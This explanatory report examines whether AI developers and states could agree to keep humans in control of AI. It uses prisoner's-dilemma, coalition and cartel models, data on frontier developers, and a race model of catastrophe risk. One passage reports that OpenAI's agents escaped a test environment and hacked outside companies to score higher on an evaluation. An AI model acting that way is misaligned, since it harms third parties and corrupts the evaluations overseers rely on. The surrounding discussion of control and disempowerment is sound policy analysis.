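# Can a few AI developers and states agree to keep humans in control?

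## What would an agreement to keep humans in control commit its parties to?

An agreement on human control of AI would be a promise among AI developers, governments or both to limit what they let AI systems decide, do or build without people. It would mainly bind frontier developers, the few companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability available, and the states where they work. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. On the same day Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the heads of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT,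 argued for limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers both companies' statements.

An oversight agreement limits how much its parties may delegate to AI, or requires human review. A pace agreement limits how fast AI capability advances, for instance by capping the computing power used in training. Burnham's principle suggests an oversight agreement, while Anthropic's delay and most of the 2026 proposals are about pace.

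Human control means that people can understand, approve, change and stop what AI systems do in decisions that matter, and that in practice they do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the opposite as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It adds that people could cause this deliberately by releasing systems that plan and act on their own. People can therefore give up control without any machine rebelling, and the case for an agreement depends on a claim about why they would.

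### Why rivals would hand decisions to AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out that claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start with cost, expecting AI systems to become better, faster or cheaper than people at most cognitive work, including judging what to do next. The calculator automated arithmetic but still needed someone who knew what to calculate, whereas AI increasingly handles both parts. A company can also copy a trained system for the price of the computing, and the copy works day and night.

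If that is right, whoever delegates gains, partly from cheap labour and partly from taking people out of the approval chain. A manager who must read and sign every decision slows a fast system to the manager's own speed.

The last premise, that those who do not delegate fall behind, turns this temptation into a pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps even uncompetitive. They expect the same of states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation while other states give more power to AI. In this account, human influence shrinks even if nobody wants it to, and institutions lose one of their reasons for serving people, which is that they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

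The premise about cost has quickly gained support. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that people stayed involved in AI-assisted cyberattacks because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage sequences. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. People who are kept involved only because AI systems are not good enough could lose that role as the systems improve.

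The evidence for the other two premises is thinner. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and do not measure what a firm loses by keeping review. Review also catches costly mistakes, so in some activities a firm that keeps it may well do better than one that doesn't. But the loss of ground could start earlier than the argument suggests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI, which could be more efficient even if their output drifts away from what people value. OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September came at a competitive cost, though this is the company's own description and concerns its pace.

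Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the account is too mechanical because it includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the resistance and open conflict that a society would produce as its situation worsened. This objection is fair, but it bears more on the account's conclusion than on its premises. A backlash could halt the decline without changing what a single firm gains by delegating. An agreement would itself be one of the counter-forces that Jedlička says the account omits.

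Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long hoped for a gentler counter-force, which he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. His evidence is that rivals became interested in Anthropic's responsible practices once job candidates cited them as a reason for turning those rivals down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which races to build superintelligence to set an example also induces the others to race. Pressure from recruiting probably does spread practices that are cheap and attractive to staff, but it does little for a practice that would lose a company its market, which is the case that matters here.

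### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that two developers, A and B, share a market worth 6. If both keep human review, or both drop it, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that developer works faster and takes the whole market. Unreviewed AI also does damage, and each developer that drops review reduces both developers' earnings by 1.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
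| **A keeps review** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −1, B: 5 |
| **A drops review** | A: 5, B: −1 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B keeps review, A earns 5 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 1 by dropping it too and loses 1 by holding out. Dropping is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore drop review and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 by keeping it. This is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma: the players choose once, and neither can bind the other. (Play that repeats, or that involves more players, changes the calculation.)

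*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists five conditions for this sort of trap: several independent actors, a yes-or-no choice that harms others, an individual reward for defecting, a joint loss when everyone defects, and difficulty of enforcement. An agreement targets the last condition. In the table, a party gains 2 points by dropping review, whatever the other side does. A penalty therefore deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 2. For a penalty of 4, that chance must be above 50%.

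The trap also depends on the damage being moderate. If the damage rises from 1 to 4 per developer, A does better by keeping review whatever B does (3 against 2 if B keeps it, −4 against −5 if B drops it). A developer that expected to be ruined along with everyone else would hold back without a treaty. Whether rivalry forces delegation therefore depends partly on how large the damage is and on whether the companies' leaders judge it correctly.

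Axios says the same dilemma applies to slowing AI development, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. Slowing down is a different choice from keeping human review, since a developer can slow down and still drop that review.

### What counts as keeping control

Review comes in degrees, although the table shows it as either present or absent. It is effective if the reviewer has time to examine the decision, knows enough to judge it, and has the authority to refuse it and sometimes does. If any of these is missing, the review is nominal, even if she signs the decision. Kulveit and colleagues foresee oversight boards that remain in place while decisions grow too complex for them, so that review itself comes to depend on more AI. A developer can therefore move from the top row of the table to the bottom without changing its organisation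 chart, which makes a promise of human review hard for outsiders to check.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the final stage of that process, in which people keep formal authority but have lost effective influence. It sensibly counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, so dependence or temporary delegation alone does not qualify. An agreement can therefore allow a good deal of delegation, provided that people keep the ability to take decisions back.

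Effective control can mean approval, where the system waits for a person to consent to each act, or supervision, where it acts while a person watches and can stop it. Approval takes far more labor. If a system takes 1,000 actions an hour and each needs one minute of attention, approval occupies about 17 people without a break, whereas one or two might be enough to supervise. But supervision protects only against harm that people can notice and halt in time. Burnham's first guardrail, that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, is a supervision standard.

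Human control without prior approval is often enough. In October Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits in a closed loop, with an automated evaluator scoring each attempt and no human input between rounds. A bad circuit wastes only a little computing time. But when an act can't be undone, only prior approval gives a person any say. An agreement that commits its parties to "human control" without specifying which form applies to which acts lets each party choose the less demanding form.

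### Four terms such an agreement could contain

The simplest term is a list of decisions that only people may make. A state's list might include the use of force and criminal sentences, and a developer's might include whether to train a new model, release it or switch off a safeguard. The list protects people's final say where mistakes are hardest to reverse, but it doesn't restrict what happens before the decision. A parliament could comply in full even if, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, its politicians still passed the laws but asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

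An agreement could set a minimum of human review for routine work, such as requiring a qualified person to examine a stated share of the changes AI makes to a developer's software, with enough time to reject them. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios, so the rule would apply to most of its code. Regular review helps people keep the habit and skill of checking, and it catches errors that nobody thought to list in advance. It cannot guarantee quality, because developers could easily meet a quota with nominal review. The burden of review also grows with the volume of AI work, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

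Under the existing White House accord with six technology companies, each signatory is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by the end of 2026, and a board committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures check a developer's controls, but none of them requires a person to review any particular action an AI system takes.

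A ceiling on AI R&D automation would restrict the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce new AI. The target is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a more capable successor with less and less human involvement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that includes a waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

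This term protects the human role at the point where losing it would compound fastest, but the current draft has several gaps. The previous model can continue the same research during the wait, someone has to decide what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and after the wait the new model may do as much of the research as the developer likes. The term also doesn't cover delegation in banks, ministries or armies. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he is nearly speechless at how inadequate 14 days is. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum would bring the total to between 360 and 540 days. That is a real difference,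 but the total is still an upper bound on the delay because older models keep working during each wait.

The fourth term is a limit on pace. It could cap computing power, but Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He names no values for these thresholds. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the mechanism as a checkpoint, where a model that reaches a defined capability cannot advance or go into use without evidence of specific safety properties. OpenAI similarly proposes successive thresholds for how far a system may exceed human intelligence. Amodei wants developers to use the time gained to work on alignment (making models do what people intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them), testing and better operations. The limit does not settle what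 the parties do with the models they already have.

### Why a limit on pace protects control only indirectly

A developer could fully comply with a pace limit and still hand its hiring, spending and security to existing models, with no person reviewing their work. For the limit to preserve human control, the parties must use the extra time to improve oversight, the improvements must work, and the parties must then adopt them even though a rival might not, which is the same dilemma shown in the table.

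*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They name stronger oversight as one of the things the world might need time for, but they don't commit to reviewing anything themselves.

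The pace of AI progress still matters to control, because the reward for dropping human review grows with the gap between what AI can do and what a reviewer can keep up with. Slower progress keeps that reward smaller for longer. A developer whose staff must understand and approve each step of AI research will also advance more slowly. The ceiling on R&D automation therefore belongs to both kinds of agreement, those on pace and those on control, which may explain why it has become the most concrete offer so far. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among the possible remedies, but they expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap and think its success depends on international coordination.

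Whatever its terms, the agreement can withstand the incentive in the table only under three conditions. The parties must be few enough for each to monitor the others and see the benefit of its own restraint. They must be able to detect a breach while they can still respond, because dropping review is still worth 2 points if no one is ever penalized for it. Outsiders must also be unable to replace the parties quickly, because the 3 points each developer earns by keeping review depend on no third company taking the market by working without it.

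## How many developers and states would have to take part?

Between two and nine companies counted as frontier developers in 2026, depending on the measure, and all nine are American or Chinese. Two companies could negotiate far more easily than nine, but their agreement would not bind the other seven, which are capable rivals.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The company Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AI models a common set of tests and ranks them by capability. The research institute Epoch AI tracks who owns the world's AI chips. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares computing clusters by the electricity they can draw, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) discusses revenue.

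| Measure | Newest figures | Who qualifies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 first, GPT-6 Astra second | Anthropic and OpenAI, then Meta | Artificial Analysis |
| Size of computing clusters | November 2026: New Carlisle 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 946 MW, Stargate Abilene 824 MW | Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Revenue | May 2026: Anthropic reportedly near $45 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the start of the year | Anthropic and OpenAI | Epoch AI |
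| Control of the chip supply chain | End of 2025: five companies own 71% of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with Nvidia as the main chip designer | Epoch AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the last row because they rent nearly all their chips. Revenue is a poor test for Google and Meta, which can pay for AI research out of advertising. The order of the clusters is also uncertain, since Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), ranks first on another Epoch AI page, at 1,246 MW. The French developer Mistral is not in any row, so the reason to invite it would be to bring in France and the European Union.

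Even on a single measure, the number of frontier developers depends on where the cutoff is set. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data for June 2026, OpenAI led with 161.3 points, followed by Anthropic with 161.0. A cutoff of 5 points below the leader includes only those two. A 7-point cutoff adds Google (155.1) and Meta (154.6). A 13-point cutoff brings the total to at least nine by adding xAI (148.9) and four Chinese developers: Alibaba (153.2), Z.ai (152.7), Moonshot (151.4) and DeepSeek (149.7). The only wide gap is between second and third place, and even that gap is uncertain because the margins of error for OpenAI's and Alibaba's best models overlap.

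A list drawn up in June would also soon have been out of date. By August, xAI's new Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). In March, xAI already ranked second in ratings based on people's votes between models, just behind Anthropic and ahead of Google and OpenAI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

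The Chinese developers qualify by capability but hardly at all by computing power. At a conference in January, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes much of the Chinese companies' success to efficient model design, which lets them do more with fewer chips. A pace agreement that covered only the owners of the largest clusters could therefore miss four of the nine most capable developers. However, public scores may overstate how capable those four are relative to American developers. Tang Jie of Z.ai told the same conference that the gap might be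 widening, because American companies hold back many of their models.

### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the shorter leads as a sign of much fiercer competition.

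But the count exaggerates how often one company displaces another. Epoch counts models, so it records a change of lead even when a developer overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so the company led for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in score, however small. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October 2025 by half a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The record for the largest data centre changes hands more slowly, but sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it at some point since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

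Turnover in which developer leads can help an agreement, because a developer that isn't sure of winning has more reason to settle. Suppose five developers compete for a prize worth 10, and an agreement would give each of them 3. A developer certain to win would refuse, but one with a one-in-five chance can expect only 2 from racing, so it should sign.

A lead that changes every few weeks can also make agreement harder, because it encourages developers to overestimate their chances, especially when they have a new model almost ready. If each of the five puts its own chance of winning at 40%, each expects 4 from racing and they all refuse to sign, although their chances add up to 200%. Developers may also disagree about when to sign. A pace agreement roughly preserves the ranking on the day it is signed, so whoever is about to take the lead will want to release its model first, and by then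 another company may be in the same position. An oversight agreement has less of this problem, because developers can still overtake each other as long as people review the work. Since companies keep the lead for longer than individual models do, the helpful effect of a changing lead is probably weaker than the seven-week figure suggests.

### The smallest coalition worth joining

Developers can benefit from restraint even if some refuse to join. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma from two players to many and used k for the size of the smallest viable coalition. If k players hold back, they are better off than if nobody did, even when everyone else carries on. The outsiders do better still, because they share the benefit without holding back.

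In a simple example, five developers each earn 10 before costs. Keeping human review costs a developer 2, and every developer that drops it does damage worth 1 to each of the five, including itself. Whatever the others do, a developer gains 1 by dropping review, because it saves 2 and loses 1 from the damage it causes.

| Developers that keep review | Each of them earns | Each of the others earns |
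|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | – |

If nobody keeps review, everyone earns 5. A developer that keeps it alone earns 4, two that keep it earn 5 each, and three earn 6 each. So k is 3, the smallest number of developers that earn more by keeping review together than they would if nobody kept it.

A viable coalition is not necessarily stable. A developer that leaves the coalition of three earns 7 instead of 6 if the other two keep restraining themselves. But those two no longer gain anything from restraint, and if they also abandon it, the developer that left earns 5. Members of the smallest viable coalition can therefore credibly threaten each other with its collapse. The threat is weaker in a coalition of four, because the three who remain after a departure still gain by continuing, and the developer that left earns 8 instead of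 7.

Schelling points out that a coalition can be too large to attract more members, because the players left outside have nothing to gain from a similar commitment. In the example, this happens as soon as three developers commit themselves firmly, because the two outsiders already earn 8 each, the same as they would if both joined. They would need another reason to join, such as a penalty, a reward or the three members' threat to disband.

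So far, the example has assumed that outsiders don't take the coalition's customers. Suppose that each outsider also costs each member business worth 1. A coalition of three now earns 4 per member, less than the 5 that each developer earns without an agreement. A coalition of four earns 6 per member, so k rises to 4. If two more developers then enter the market and drop review, the four members earn 2 each, less than the 3 they would earn if everybody dropped it. The agreement would stop being worthwhile even though no member had broken it, and at least five of the seven developers would have to join to make it worthwhile again.

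In Schelling's shipping examples, shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, however many others use the light. Whalers who limit their catch have to worry about how many boats stay outside the agreement, since enough unrestrained boats can wipe out the benefit. Developers' published safety research resembles the lighthouse. Human review in a competitive market is closer to whaling, and so is a limit on the pace of development if a single outsider's system could do the damage that the members are slowing down to avoid.

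Schelling assumes identical players, though he allows one with twice the usual influence to count as two. Computing power is a rough way to weight AI developers like this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each developer's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for xAI. The first three have 74% of that total, so a coalition of them could count for more than three of five equal players. But the estimates for Google and Meta are very uncertain, and the figures leave out the Chinese developers. The real costs and damages are also unknown, so k for actual companies is a matter of judgement.

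### Why suppliers may matter more than laboratories

A newcomer that refuses to sign an agreement still needs chips to train a frontier model. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. Chip ownership has also become more concentrated, with the share held by the five companies in the census table rising from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Unlike other developers, these suppliers could penalize a party that breaks the agreement, or a company that never joined it, by withholding chips.

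A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, relies on this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a pace agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and track new chips as they leave the few factories that make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

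Suppliers are not neutral, though. Google designs chips, rents them to Anthropic and competes with Anthropic's models. xAI, another rival, has agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A supplier that cut off a customer might be enforcing the agreement or just removing a competitor, and one that did not report a breach would keep collecting rent. A developer outside the agreement could also look for computing power elsewhere, since Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

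Chip suppliers are much less useful for an oversight agreement. They can count chips and may be able to tell training from everyday use, but a chip runs the same way whether or not a person has approved the decision it computes. So a supplier could punish a developer for dropping human review only after someone else discovered it.

The supply chain also changes which states matter. If only the developers counted, two states would be enough, because five of the nine developers are in the United States and the other four are in China. Scher and colleagues therefore treat these two states as the essential parties, and they want few parties to have a say in amending the treaty so that it can adapt quickly. They still aim for worldwide membership, because they expect that if only these two halted, the next closest country would take the lead within a couple of years.

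The Netherlands and Taiwan have no developer among the nine, but either could obstruct an agreement that depends on tracking chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest structures. China cannot yet build these machines itself, as eWeek notes. Dutch and Taiwanese influence over China may shrink, however, because foreign suppliers cannot withhold chips that China makes itself. Brookings reports that Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to favour its own industry.

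### The firms that use AI

The companies under pressure to drop human review are mostly customers of the developers: banks, insurers, retailers and many thousands of others. An agreement among five or nine developers wouldn't bind these customers. A developer could require human review in its terms of service, but a customer that found this too expensive could move to one without such terms, or run a model with open weights on its own machines. Airbnb, an American company, already relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, according to Brookings.

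Each industry also has its own dilemma and its own smallest viable coalition. An insurer that keeps human review of claims loses business to insurers that drop it, even if every frontier developer carefully reviews its own research. Thousands of firms could hardly negotiate an agreement among themselves, but they may not need to. Schelling observes that a coalition can be an existing organisation that decides for its members, and a state can do this by law for all the firms in its territory. The number of states needed for an oversight agreement on the use of AI therefore depends on how many have firms that compete with each other. One state may be enough for hospitals or courts, which have few foreign rivals, but software and finance would need most of the large economies.

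## Why does agreement get harder as the number of parties grows?

As more parties join an agreement, each member usually gets a smaller share of what the agreement protects and has more rivals to take business from if it cheats. Breaches also become harder to trace and punish. Economists worked this out for price cartels, in which rival firms agree to keep prices high, and much of their reasoning applies to AI developers that agree to hold back. But developers share a danger as well as a market, and under some conditions this makes a larger group easier to hold together.

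### When rivals meet again

The two developers in the prisoner's dilemma chose only once. Rivals that meet every month can retaliate if one of them breaks a promise, so keeping a promise can be in a rival's interest even where no court enforces it.

Suppose n firms sell the same product and together earn 100 a month at the cartel price, so each earns 100/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost 100 that month. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody earns anything from the next month on.

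Whether cheating pays depends on how much the firms care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of next month's profit is worth today. A firm that keeps its promise earns 100/n this month, δ × 100/n next month and so on, which adds up to (100/n)/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats earns 100 once. The promise therefore holds if (100/n)/(1 − δ) is at least 100, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

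| Firms | Monthly profit of each | Lowest δ at which the promise holds | Highest monthly interest rate this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 11% |

Ordinary interest rates are far below 11% a month, so ten patient firms could in theory sustain a cartel. But δ also reflects the chance that there is no next month. If the race has a 15% chance of ending each month, perhaps because one developer gets too far ahead to catch, δ can't exceed 0.85, which is high enough for five firms but not for ten. A "month" is the time the others need to react, so slow detection lowers δ just as impatience does. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain, since firms may still charge low prices forever if each expects the others to.

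The same calculation applies to other promises, including agreements on oversight and pace, provided the other parties can see a breach and respond by giving up their own restraint. A party that breaks its promise gains once and loses in every later round. The promise holds only if δ is at least the one-time gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per round. For the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma, the gain and the loss per round are both 2, so δ must be at least 0.5.

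### Tracing a breach and punishing it

The economist George Stigler pointed out in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cheating firm offers discounts secretly to chosen customers, so its rivals have to infer them from the business they lose. Suppose a cheat wins 18 customers. A single rival loses all 18, but nine rivals lose only two each. If customer numbers usually vary by five or so from month to month, the single rival will notice and none of the nine will. The nine could pool their figures, but then each has to trust what the others report. Stigler observed that a government solves this problem for a cartel of bidders when it opens sealed bids in public, because every member then sees every price.

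No such public price shows whether a developer has kept human review. A developer that sees a rival releasing products faster can't tell whether the rival has dropped review, hired better engineers or bought more chips. It faces this problem with every rival, and the number of pairs rises from one with two developers to 36 with nine. A limit on training compute is easier to check, though a developer may still hide what it runs on its chips.

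In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argue that cooperation among states depends on how far their interests overlap, how much they value future dealings and how many of them there are. Having more parties makes it harder to punish a breach, because the others must identify the defector, aim the retaliation at it, and have enough reason to retaliate even when doing so hurts them too.

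Two parties have little trouble punishing a breach. In a group of nine, a developer that retaliates by dropping its own review also hurts the seven that kept their word, and they may mistake this for a second breach. Each developer would also rather leave the punishing to someone else. Axelrod and Keohane think that institutions can help by setting standards, collecting information and breaking a many-sided problem into two-sided ones. A chip supplier that cuts off one customer also makes the problem two-sided, because the penalty falls on that customer alone.

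### Experimental markets and real cartels

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) tested the effect of group size in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*. Participants played firms in fixed groups of two, three, four or five. In each of 25 rounds, they each chose how much to produce, and a higher total output lowered the price for everyone.

Prices fall as the number of firms grows even when the firms don't cooperate, so a lower price in a larger group doesn't by itself mean that cooperation has failed. With a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, a perfect cartel would hold output to 50% of the fully competitive level. Firms that don't cooperate, and each choose the best response to the others' output, produce 67% of that level with two firms, 75% with three, 80% with four and 83% with five. A group is cooperating if it produces less than the benchmark for its size.

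Some of the pairs colluded. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as the benchmark predicts. Groups of four or five never colluded; they produced roughly the benchmark amount or more, and some came close to full competition. Taken alone, this would suggest that an understanding among AI developers breaks down somewhere between two and four parties.

However, these players could not talk to each other, whereas parties to an agreement can. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) let players communicate in price-setting groups of up to eight. Talking raised profits at every group size and helped medium-sized groups most. Pairs often colluded without talking. The limit of three therefore applies more to tacit restraint, where each developer watches the others and hopes they hold back, than to a negotiated agreement.

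Real cartels fit the theory only loosely. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Secret cheating ended some, but new competitors and the need to renegotiate when conditions changed were greater problems. The studies they reviewed show no simple link between the number of firms and success, partly because large cartels often had a trade association to monitor members. The evidence comes mostly from cartels the authorities caught, so it may leave out the best-hidden ones, which could well be the smallest.

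In the French mobile market, the entry of one more firm ended the restraint among the existing three. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research on the three established operators, which had avoided launching low-cost brands that would undercut their own main offers. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched such brands to defend themselves.

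Renegotiation may be the more serious problem for AI developers, since any threshold they agree on could be out of date within months. If every party must consent to a change and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, two parties will agree 81% of the time, five 59% and nine 39%. Majority voting would remove the need for unanimity, but a developer that expects to be outvoted on a matter of survival has a reason not to join.

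### What a month of delay costs a laboratory

A price war costs firms their profits, but an AI race could also end in a catastrophe that no competitor survives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both in a model of competing laboratories and calculates what would persuade one of them to accept another month of delay. The model covers only the pace of development, not whether people review what the AI does.

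Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The race begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that goes more slowly reaches the end later, but with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins commercial leadership, worth Π.

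The calculation uses five quantities:

- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same money a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π is the prize as a share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). It is not the number 3.14.
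- V is the reduction in danger if every laboratory takes one month longer. Danger here means cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

A laboratory that delays alone by a month removes only its own part of the danger, V/N. It also pays for the delay in two ways. It loses r because its money arrives later, and it loses some of its chance at the prize. In an even race that chance is 1/N, and a month's delay lowers it by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize, and dividing by the laboratory's expected stake of Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. So the laboratory accepts the month only if

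V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, and both of its terms grow with N. The first grows because each laboratory counts a smaller fraction of the danger it causes. The second grows because there are more rivals to win the prize from, even though the prize becomes a smaller share of the total. A common rule that binds everyone has a hurdle of only r, because all the laboratories slow down together and none falls behind.

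With a prize three times as large as B, Gan obtains these results:

| Laboratories | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
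| 3 under a common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Four laboratories put everything into research except the 5% that the model reserves for safety. Adding a fifth laboratory would change nothing, because the four already go as fast as they can.

The inputs are illustrative, and the row for three laboratories consists mostly of them. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that three racing laboratories use half their computing power for research, and then chooses κ to produce that result. The model generates the change from row to row, which is also sensitive to the inputs. If a head start matters half as much, three laboratories use 8% of their computing power for research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. If Gan instead starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe at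 full speed, the hurdle for three laboratories is 1.7% a month, still nearly seven times the hurdle under a common rule.

The steady rise also depends on the table's assumption that a given research share carries the same total danger however many laboratories there are, so each added laboratory makes the others' portions of that danger smaller. Gan also considers the case where every laboratory brings a fixed danger of its own. With the same inputs, his formula gives hurdles of about 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, research shares can therefore fall as laboratories are added. The total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates, from one laboratory to five, because more laboratories are doing something dangerous.

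In this model, restraint by one laboratory achieves little. If one of three laboratories cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring.

The number of rivals also affects whether they respond to restraint by slowing down or speeding up. In a nearly even race among N laboratories, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). That threshold is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. If the prize Π is 3B, a single rival would slow down, two rivals would not react, and three or more would want to speed up. A developer that hopes to lead by example therefore has its best chance when it has only one competitor.

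### The same chips in more hands

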